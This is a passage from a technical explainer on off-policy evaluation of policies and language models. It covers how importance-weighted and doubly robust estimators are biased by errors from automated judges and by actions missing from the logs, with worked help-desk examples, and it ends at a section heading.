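# Off-policy evaluation with noisy automated reward labels and unsupported actions

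## What off-policy evaluation estimates and from what data

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. Statisticians, economists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning about learning to act from rewards) study it, mostly for settings where trying a new rule is expensive, risky or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists health care, education, recommendation, dialogue systems and robotics as examples. Developers of large language models face the same problem when they have many stored conversations with an old model and want to know how a new one would perform.

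As an example, a customer sends a question to a help desk. The question and anything else the desk knows about the customer form the *context* $x$. The desk answers with one of several possible replies, the *action* $a$, and later records whether the reply solved the problem. This record is the *reward* $r$, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid x)$ assigns a probability to every possible action in each context. The *log* is the list of recorded triples $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$. The *logging policy* $\pi_0$ chose the replies in the log, and the *target policy* $\pi$ is the one the desk is thinking of adopting. Many authors call them the behavior policy and the evaluation policy.

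The log holds only the reward of the reply that the desk sent. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. A plain average of the logged rewards therefore measures the logging policy. To measure the target policy directly, the desk would have to try it on customers, which takes time and exposes them to replies that may be worse. Firms with many candidate policies use old logs to decide which ones to test live. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe this practice for the home page of a streaming service.

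### The policy value

Let $q(x,a)$ stand for the *true reward*: the average outcome of action $a$ in context $x$, as the outcome that matters would measure it. The *policy value* is the average true reward that a policy would earn over the contexts of interest:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big].$$

The formula gives the average true reward when contexts are drawn from the population and the target policy chooses an action for each. The contexts come from the same population whichever policy is in use. If a new policy changed who writes to the help desk or what they ask, the formula would describe only the old population.

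### Four estimators

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) keeps the logged rewards and changes how much each one counts. The propensity of an action is the probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ with which the logging policy chose it. Each record gets an importance weight $w$, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

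The weighting works because a reply that the target policy would send three times as often as the logging policy did counts three times. In a given context $x$, the expected weighted reward is $\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)$. The propensities $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ cancel, leaving $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$.

*Self-normalized IPS* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

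$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The average weight has expectation 1, so dividing by it changes nothing in the long run, but it corrects for a log that by chance contains too many or too few heavily weighted records. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out that the division also removes two problems with plain IPS. A plain IPS estimate can fall outside the range of possible rewards, and adding a constant to every reward may not shift the estimate by that constant. The division introduces a slight bias in small samples, which vanishes as the log grows.

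The *direct method* leaves the weights out. It takes a prediction $\hat q(x,a)$ of the true reward, perhaps from a model that someone fitted to the log, and averages it over the actions of the target policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

If the predictions are right on average for the actions that the target policy takes, their average is the policy value.

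The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors seen in the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

The second term applies IPS to the errors to estimate how far off the direct method is, and corrects for it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, introduced the estimator for contextual bandits, the technical name for problems of this kind, in which one action follows each context and only that action's reward is observed. They took the form from work on regression by Cassel and colleagues in 1976, and they explain it using a survey that many people decline to answer. A pollster can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, or can predict the missing answers from age and income. The doubly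 robust estimator combines these two approaches.

### The four estimators on one log

Suppose the help desk receives one kind of question and has two possible replies, a short one and a detailed one. The logging policy sends the short reply with probability 0.8 and the detailed reply with probability 0.2. The target policy would send them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The short reply truly solves the problem 50% of the time and the detailed reply 75% of the time, so the target policy's value is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.65$.

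The log has 20 records. Sixteen are short replies, 8 of which solved the problem, and 4 are detailed replies, 3 of which did. The raw average is 11 out of 20, or 0.55, which is the value of the logging policy. The weights are $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for a short reply and $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for a detailed one.

- IPS gives $(8\times 0.5 + 3\times 3)/20 = 13/20 = 0.65$.
- The weights add up to $16\times 0.5 + 4\times 3 = 20$, so self-normalized IPS also gives $13/20 = 0.65$.
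- The direct method, with the success rates in the log as predictions, gives $0.4\times 0.5 + 0.6\times 0.75 = 0.65$.
- The prediction errors sum to zero for each reply, so the doubly robust estimator adds nothing to the direct method and gives 0.65.

The agreement is exact only because the log exactly matches the true probabilities. One more success among the four detailed replies would have moved all four estimates to 0.80. If the log had contained 14 short and 6 detailed replies, and all 20 had solved the problem, IPS would have returned 1.25, an impossible success rate, and self-normalized IPS would have returned 1.

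The estimators come apart when an ingredient is wrong. Suppose that the analyst uses a crude prediction of 0.5 for both replies, or believes wrongly that the logging policy tossed a fair coin, or makes both mistakes at once:

| Estimator | All correct | Wrong predictions | Wrong propensities | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
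| Direct method | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The last row shows what "doubly robust" means: the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues proved in 2011 that the bias is a product of the two errors. With $\hat\pi_0$ for the propensity that the analyst believes in, and for a target policy that randomizes,

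$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Only the detailed reply contributes to the bias in the last column of the table. Its prediction is 0.25 too low and its propensity factor is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$, so the bias is $0.6\times(-0.25)\times 0.6 = -0.09$, which is the gap between 0.65 and 0.56.

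The product of the two errors is small when both are small, but the propensity factor can exceed 1 in magnitude. If the analyst believed that the desk had sent the detailed reply only 5% of the time, the factor would be $1 - 0.2/0.05 = -3$, and the correction would move the crude direct estimate from 0.50 to 1.10. When someone underestimates a propensity by more than half, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than the direct method.

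The doubly robust estimator did well in the 2011 experiments, where the propensities were known. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets, treated each possible label as an action, and hid the outcome of every label except one drawn at random. They estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining outcomes and repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased. The direct method, which used a linear model too simple for the data, had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than the IPS estimates, because the weights multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards.

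### The conditions behind the agreement

Two conditions made the columns of that table come out as they did.

**Correct rewards.** The recorded reward $r$ is correct on average, meaning that its mean among records with context $x$ and action $a$ is $q(x,a)$. Random noise in individual records averages out, but a systematic error, such as a grader scoring long replies too high, biases the estimate.

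**Full support** means that the logging policy can take every action that the target policy can take in the same context, so $\pi_0(a\mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x) > 0$. Without this, the cancellation in the IPS algebra fails because reweighting cannot account for replies that the desk never sent.

Double robustness protects against errors in either the reward predictions or the propensities, but not against noisy reward labels or unsupported actions. The estimator corrects its predictions using the recorded rewards, even when those are wrong, and it can do so only for logged actions.

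The weighted estimators also need propensities that are known or well estimated. A system that randomizes its choices can record the probability of each choice at the time, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the propensities by fitting a model of the old policy's behavior.

Accurate labels can still violate the condition of correct rewards if something outside the recorded context influences both the choice of action and the reward. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this problem where users pick the language model themselves, so the action is the choice of model. A reader who likes concise prose may select a model known for it and also rate its summaries generously. The logged ratings then come from users who favor that model, and the average user might rate it lower. Collecting more of the same data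 doesn't remove this bias. Their remedy is to combine a small experiment that assigns models at random with reruns of each model on stored prompts. The problem doesn't arise if the logging policy picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context.

Even with full support, the accuracy of an estimate from a finite log depends on *overlap*, meaning how much probability the logging policy gives to the actions that the target policy favors. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalog of 10,000 items and a target policy that spreads its recommendations evenly over the ten best items. A logging policy that picks uniformly from the whole catalog has full support, but on average only one record in 1,000 shows an item that the target policy would recommend, and each such record has a weight of 1,000. In a log of 1,000 records, more than a third of the time no relevant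 record turns up and IPS returns zero. If exactly one turns up and the user streamed the item, IPS returns 1. A logging policy that concentrated on ten items with high estimated rewards needed only 1,000 records to match the accuracy that uniform logging reached with 100,000.

### Language models as policies

For a language model, the context is the prompt, including any instructions and earlier turns of the conversation, and the action is usually the whole response. The policy is the model together with its settings. Its probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, the word fragments that make up the text. The reward is the quality of the response, which in practice is often scored by a *judge*, either a learned reward model or a second language model instructed to grade. A *reference label* is a costly label, usually from a human, that the evaluators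 treat as the truth.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examines whether human feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. The logging model produces a ranked list of responses, and people reorder it. The reward is 1 if the model's top-ranked response is also the one people prefer. The paper derives IPS, direct and doubly robust estimators for such lists. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) works with single responses and defines policy value by the formula given above, with a human rating as the true reward.

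The direct method cannot sum over every possible response, so the evaluator runs the target model on $N$ prompts and averages the judge's scores for the sampled responses. The doubly robust version adds the judge's weighted errors on the $n$ logged responses that have reference labels.

Language models differ from the help desk in this sampling step. Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that no one can run the target policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observe that with language models, generating text is cheap and grading it reliably is expensive. An evaluator can therefore work from the logs alone, score fresh responses from the new model, or combine the two. In their experiments, a reference label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score, even though a stronger model, GPT-5, supplied the reference labels instead of people. Expert labels cost far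 more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave about 3,070 judgments of written work, and the estimated value of their time was $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI already evaluates unreleased models on old conversations. Researchers remove the old model's response from a stored conversation, have the candidate model write a new one, and grade the result for undesired behavior. They used about 1.3 million conversations and, after release, compared the predicted rates of undesired behavior with the rates in real traffic. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers measured both rates the same way, so the comparison tests how well the replayed conversations resemble real use. It tests the graders much less well, because a grader with a constant bias would make the same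 error both times.

Human labels apply only to the responses that people read, so rerunning a model produces new responses without labels. Xiang and colleagues note that the labeled responses typically came from earlier models. For a new model's responses, the judge's score is often the only reward available.

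## How errors in judged rewards bias the estimate

Suppose that the help desk stops asking customers whether a reply solved their problem and has a judge score every logged reply instead. Full support still holds, so only the rewards are in doubt. The judge's score for record $i$ is

$$s_i = q(x_i,a_i) + b(x_i,a_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $q$ is the true reward. The *judge bias* $b(x,a)$ is the judge's average score for action $a$ in context $x$ minus the true reward. The random error $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero for every context and action. A judge that scores the same reply 0.6 on one run and 0.7 on the next makes random errors, while a judge that adds 0.1 to every long reply is biased.

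### Random error and judge bias in a weighted average

In the expected value of IPS, the propensities cancel as they did with true rewards, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}] = V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\, b(x,a)\Big].$$

The random error drops out because it averages to zero among records that share a context and an action, and those records all have the same weight. The second term is the average judge bias under the target policy. It doesn't contain the weights or the logging policy, so neither better overlap nor a longer log reduces it. The direct method has the same bias when it averages the judge's scores over the target policy's actions. As the log grows, the bias of self-normalized IPS approaches this value too.

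Suppose the judge scores the detailed reply 0.10 too high and the short one 0.05 too low. The target policy sends the detailed reply 60% of the time, so its bias is $0.6\times 0.10 - 0.4\times 0.05 = 0.04$, and its estimate converges to 0.69 instead of 0.65. The logging policy sends the detailed reply only 20% of the time, so its bias is $0.2\times 0.10 - 0.8\times 0.05 = -0.02$, which gives 0.53 instead of 0.55. The estimated improvement is therefore 0.16, while the true improvement is 0.10. If the judge had scored both replies 0.10 too high, both values would have been too high by the same amount, and the difference between them would have been correct. Judge bias distorts the comparison only when it varies between the actions on which the policies differ.

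Random error costs precision. If it has variance $\sigma^2$ for every action, it adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n}$$

to the variance of IPS. The average squared weight $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ also governs the rest of the variance, as Landesberg and Narayan note. At the help desk it is $0.8\times 0.5^2 + 0.2\times 3^2 = 2$, so the weighting doubles the effect of the judge's noise. In the simulated catalog from the previous section, with uniform logging, it is 1,000. A log of 1,000 records then carries as much judge noise as a single unweighted score.

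With $\sigma = 0.3$, the judge's noise at the help desk has a standard deviation of 0.013 over 1,000 records and 0.0004 over a million, but the bias is 0.04 in both cases. An ordinary confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value as the data accumulate. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments with 4,961 prompts and five policies, 95% intervals around raw judge scores missed the reference value in all 50 repetitions.

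For language models, the split between $\varepsilon$ and $b(x,a)$ depends on what counts as the action. If the action is a whole response, and the judge always gives the same text the same score, then $\varepsilon$ is zero and all of the judge's errors are part of $b(x,a)$. Many of these errors can still cancel, because they affect the estimate only through their average over the target policy's responses. The errors that remain are related to a feature that the policy's responses share, such as their length.

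### Yes/no verdicts

Judges often return a verdict instead of a score: the reply solved the problem or it didn't. Two numbers describe such a judge. *Sensitivity* ($Se$) is the share of good replies that it accepts, and *specificity* ($Sp$) is the share of bad replies that it rejects. A policy with true success rate $V$ collects acceptances from its good replies at rate $Se$ and from its bad ones at rate $1-Sp$, so the judged rate is

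$$Se\cdot V + (1-Sp)(1-V) = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,V.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the true success rate is $V$, the judged rate is $0.3 + 0.6V$, which ranges from 0.3 for a policy that never succeeds to 0.9 for one that always succeeds. The judged rate is too high when $V$ is below 0.75, because the judge wrongly accepts more replies than it wrongly rejects, and too low when $V$ is above 0.75.

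The formula also shows why mistakes that look random usually bias the estimate when the label is yes or no. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, its mistakes on good replies lower the judged rate and its mistakes on bad replies raise it, so they cancel only when half the replies are good. When 90% are good, the first kind of mistake is nine times as common, and the judged rate is $0.1 + 0.8\times 0.9 = 0.82$ instead of 0.9.

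The multiplier $Se+Sp-1$, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If the error rates are the same for both policies, the judged gap between them is $J$ times the true gap. With the judge of Lee and colleagues, the help desk policies' true values of 0.55 and 0.65 become judged values of 0.63 and 0.69, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes a simulation with a true gap of 0.05 and a $J$ of 0.3, which would leave a judged gap of 0.015.

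### When the order of two policies survives

Shrinkage does not change which policy has the higher judged rate if $J$ is positive and the error rates are alike for both policies, but it does increase the number of labels needed to detect the difference. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 fresh responses from each policy. With true labels, the gap of 0.10 is 4.6 standard errors. With the judge's verdicts, the gap of 0.06 is 2.8 standard errors, and reaching 4.6 again takes about 2,600 verdicts per policy. At the 16-to-1 price ratio in Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, those verdicts would cost as much as about 160 reference labels. The number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$, so a comparison using a judge with $J = 0.3$ requires about 11 times as many labels as one using a perfect judge.

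This argument fails if the error rates differ between the policies. Suppose the judge scores the old policy as before, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, giving a judged rate of 0.63. The new policy's replies are plainer, and the judge rejects more of them, good and bad alike, so its sensitivity falls to 0.8 and its specificity rises to 0.8. The new policy's judged rate is $0.2 + 0.6\times 0.65 = 0.59$. The better policy now scores lower, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

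$J$ is 0.6 for both policies in this example, so an equal $J$ does not protect the order. When $J$ is equal, the judged gap is

$$J\,(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}) - (Sp_{\text{new}} - Sp_{\text{old}}).$$

With a true gap of 0.10, the order flips once the specificities differ by more than 0.06. With a true gap of 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.012. Small differences in error rates can therefore decide close comparisons, where people most want a judge's help.

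Many evaluations show the judge two responses and count how often it prefers model A's. Fiedler notes that the same formula applies, with the judged win rate in place of the success rate. Sensitivity is then the share of comparisons people would award to A that the judge also awards to A, and specificity is the same share for B. A judge that favors A, perhaps because both come from the same developer, has a higher sensitivity than specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judged win rate exceeds 50% whenever A's true win rate exceeds one third, so A can come out ahead even when people prefer B's responses in most comparisons.

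### Double robustness with wrong labels

The guarantee that Dudík and colleagues proved for the doubly robust estimator takes the average recorded reward as the truth. If a judge supplied the recorded rewards, the correction measures how far the predictions are from the judge. With correct propensities, the expected value in a given context is

$$\sum_a \pi\,\hat q + \sum_a \pi\,(q + b - \hat q) = \sum_a \pi\, q + \sum_a \pi\, b.$$

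The prediction $\hat q$ cancels and the judge bias remains. The help desk's example, with the same biases as before, shows what happens to good predictions and bad ones:

| Predictions for the short and detailed reply | Direct method | Correction | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards (0.50, 0.75) | 0.65 | +0.04 | 0.69 |
| Crude guess (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | +0.19 | 0.69 |
| Fitted to the judge's scores (0.45, 0.85) | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

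In the top row, the analyst started with the correct value, 0.65, and the correction moved it to the judge's value. The bottom row is the likely case in practice, because analysts usually fit the predictions to the same log. The correction is then zero, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that the predictions are accurate.

Wrong propensities complicate the bias without removing it. With $\rho = \pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ for the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one, the bias is

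$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi\,(\hat q - q)(1-\rho) + \sum_a \pi\,\rho\, b\Big].$$

The first sum is the product of errors from the previous section. The second sum contains the judge bias, and accurate predictions don't change it. If the predictions match the judge's average scores, so that $\hat q = q + b$, the two sums add up to the average judge bias whatever the propensities are. The estimator is then doubly robust for the policy's judged value rather than its true value.

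A correction built from reference labels avoids this, because $b$ no longer appears in the recorded reward. The doubly robust version for language models described earlier uses such a correction.

### Measured errors on questions with known answers

How much a judge's errors bias the estimate depends on how they vary between policies. Researchers can measure this variation most cleanly on questions with answer keys. Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two larger models, prompted to act as judges, marked each response correct or incorrect. The table gives $J$ for each judge on each model's responses, and the difference with its 95% interval.

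| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's responses than Qwen's. The interval for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology responses includes zero, so its verdicts there may have been no better than chance. The judges did better in mathematics, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts still favored the wrong model by 4.6 percentage points, when the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. A correction that assumed equal error rates for the two models gave a confident but wrong ranking in one of the biology comparisons.

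These results also bear on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor text from itself or related models. Gemma 4 did badly at grading biology responses from a model in its own family, but Mistral Large, from another developer, had nearly the same trouble with them, so the responses themselves were probably hard for any judge to grade. $J$ can't show whether Gemma 4 favored them, because it combines errors in a model's favor with errors against it. A test of self-preference would have to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, with judges from several families grading the same responses.

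### Length, style and disagreement between judges

Free-form answers have more surface features for a judge to reward. Landesberg and Narayan attribute many wrong rankings to length and style, because judges often score longer and more elaborate responses higher regardless of quality. They also point to sycophantic replies, such as "You're absolutely right!", which score well with cheap judges but do little for users.

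In one experiment, a map from judge scores to reference labels, fitted on a base model's responses, remained accurate on average for three other policies: a near copy of the base model, a stronger model, and one with a different prompt. For a policy designed to be unhelpful, the mapped scores were 0.31 too high on average. The judge's errors were therefore similar across the ordinary policies but very different for the unusual one. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the 0.31 figure measures how far a cheaper judge departs from a stronger one and doesn't capture errors that both make.

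Using several judges reduces the effect of independent mistakes but not of shared biases. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves a bound for judges that make independent mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. If each response is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the chance that the best-weighted vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of judges. With 25 judges that are each right 70% of the time, that chance is below 6%. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, provided someone knows to reverse its votes. Judges that all favor long responses do not make independent mistakes, so adding more of them does not remove that bias.

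Li also tested panels on four benchmarks with known answers. Two panels were made up of prompted language models, with 38 and 53 judges, and two were mainly or entirely learned reward models, with 104 and 174. Li fitted a rule on half of the comparisons to turn the panel's votes into a probability that a given response was the better one, then tested the rule on the other half. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the negative log-likelihood, the standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, by 19% and 22% for the prompted judges and by 31% and 123% for the reward models. The weaker judges had helped because their disagreement showed which comparisons were hard. Without the fitted rule, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the results, so their disagreement is useful mainly when the evaluator has reference labels to interpret it.

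### Open-ended work

Research proposals have no answer key, and experts often disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 short descriptions of research problems. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each problem. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

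At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement with other researchers on these pairs is 77%. The pairs are therefore easier to judge than a random sample of proposals would be.

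The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time. It reached that score only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort. The other models ranged down to about 41%, and nearly all were within the margin of chance, roughly ten percentage points either way. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they lead on general tests of agents.

Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for the first position, but the models with the largest order effects still did worst. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts,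 but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Favoritism toward a model's own text can't explain these errors, because one model wrote all the proposals.

A judge with 60% accuracy, whose errors are equally likely in both directions, has $J = 0.2$. If a new model's proposals were better than an old model's in 70% of comparisons, the win rate measured with this judge would be 54%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. The judge would also have to make the same errors on both models' proposals, and a new model that answered its prompts more literally would break that condition.

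## What happens when the logs lack the new policy's actions

Now suppose that every recorded reward is correct, and that the help desk's new policy can offer the customer a phone call, which the old policy never did. The old policy sends the short reply with probability 0.8 and the detailed reply with probability 0.2, as before. The new policy sends the short reply with probability 0.3, sends the detailed reply with probability 0.4, and offers a call with probability 0.3. Calls solve 90% of problems, so the new policy's value is $0.3\times 0.5 + 0.4\times 0.75 + 0.3\times 0.9 = 0.72$.

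The log contains no calls, no matter how long it is. A call is an *unsupported action*, meaning that the target policy can take it in this context but the logging policy never does.

### What each estimator puts in the gap

Write $U(x)$ for the set of actions with $\pi_0(a\mid x) = 0$. Only the other actions can appear in the log, so the expected value of IPS is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)} \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)\Big] = V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

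The propensities cancel as usual for the actions in the log, but the sum has no terms for the other actions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the bias is therefore minus the reward that the target policy would earn from these unsupported actions. At the help desk, IPS converges to 0.45, which leaves out the 0.27 that the calls would have earned.

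IPS in effect gives every unsupported action a reward of 0, so its error depends on which outcome is recorded as 0. Suppose the desk records 0 for a solved problem and −1 for an unsolved one, instead of 1 and 0. The new policy's value is then −0.28, and IPS converges to $0.3\times(-0.5) + 0.4\times(-0.25) = -0.25$. On the original scale this estimate is 0.75, which is 0.03 too high, whereas the same information recorded as 1 and 0 gave an estimate that was 0.27 too low.

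The size of this effect depends on the *unsupported mass*, the share of the target policy's probability that falls on unsupported actions:

$$m = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\Big].$$

Sachdeva and colleagues use the term support divergence for $m$, the average probability that the new policy chooses an action the logging policy never takes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the bias of inverse propensity scoring (IPS) by $-c\,m$. Here $m = 0.3$ and $c = -1$, so the bias rises by 0.3.

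Self-normalized IPS doesn't depend on the scale. It divides by the average weight, which converges to $1-m$ (proved below), so the estimate converges to $0.45/0.7 = 0.64$. This is the value the policy would have if each unsupported action earned the average reward of the supported part. That assumed reward is too low at this desk, but it would be too high at a desk that had stopped offering calls because they rarely helped.

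The doubly robust estimator can correct its predictions only for logged actions, so it fills the gap with the uncorrected predictions, and their errors become its bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

For actions missing from the logs, the estimator is no more robust than the direct method. If the analyst predicts that calls solve 60% of problems, the estimate converges to 0.63.

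| Estimator | Reward it implies for a call | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, rewards 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| IPS, rewards −1 and 0, converted back | 1 | 0.75 | +0.03 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Doubly robust, prediction 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.72 | |

### The average weight as a check

An analyst can estimate $m$ without knowing anything about the missing rewards. The expected weight of a logged record is

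$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)} \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\Big] = 1 - m.$$

The last step holds because the target policy's probabilities sum to 1 in each context. The calculation uses only the weights of the logged actions. At the help desk, a short reply has a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ and a detailed one has a weight of $0.4/0.2 = 2$. Their average is $0.8\times 0.375 + 0.2\times 2 = 0.7$. With 1,000 records the standard error is about 0.02, so the average is clearly below 1.

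The check needs more records when the logging policy rarely takes some of the supported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight differs from $1-m$ by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2 p_{\min}^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive propensity. Under this bound, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 records if $p_{\min}$ is 0.2 and 7.4 million if it is 0.01. The bound is pessimistic, so fewer records may be enough.

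Wrongly recorded propensities can also pull the average weight below 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends comparing the average weight with 1 alongside confidence intervals and the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance. The effective sample size alone can miss unsupported actions. If the logging policy always takes the same action and the target policy takes it 10% of the time, every weight is 0.1. Equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, even though the data contain none of the actions the target policy takes the other 90% of the time.

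### How much a wrong choice can cost

Firms often evaluate many policies and adopt the one with the highest estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a worst-case result for this practice. For any set of candidates that includes the logging policy, and rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, there is a way of assigning rewards to actions such that choosing by IPS can lose at least

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\max_{\pi} m(\pi)$$

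compared with the best candidate, even with unlimited data. The proof gives every supported action the lowest reward and every unsupported action the highest. If the lowest reward is 0 or more, no candidate then has a higher IPS estimate than the logging policy, so IPS can select the logging policy although the candidate with the most unsupported mass is the best.

In their numerical example, by contrast, rewards lie between −1 and 0, so a reward of 0 for unsupported actions is the highest possible. A good policy has a value of −0.1, and all its actions are in the log. A bad policy has a value of −0.7 and an unsupported mass of 0.6. If its unsupported actions all have reward −1, they contribute −0.6 to its value but nothing to its IPS estimate, so both policies have an estimate of −0.1. With slightly more unsupported mass, IPS would rank the bad policy higher. One such candidate is enough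 to cause the error, and a search over many policies is likely to find it.

### Dropping actions, filling in rewards or limiting policies

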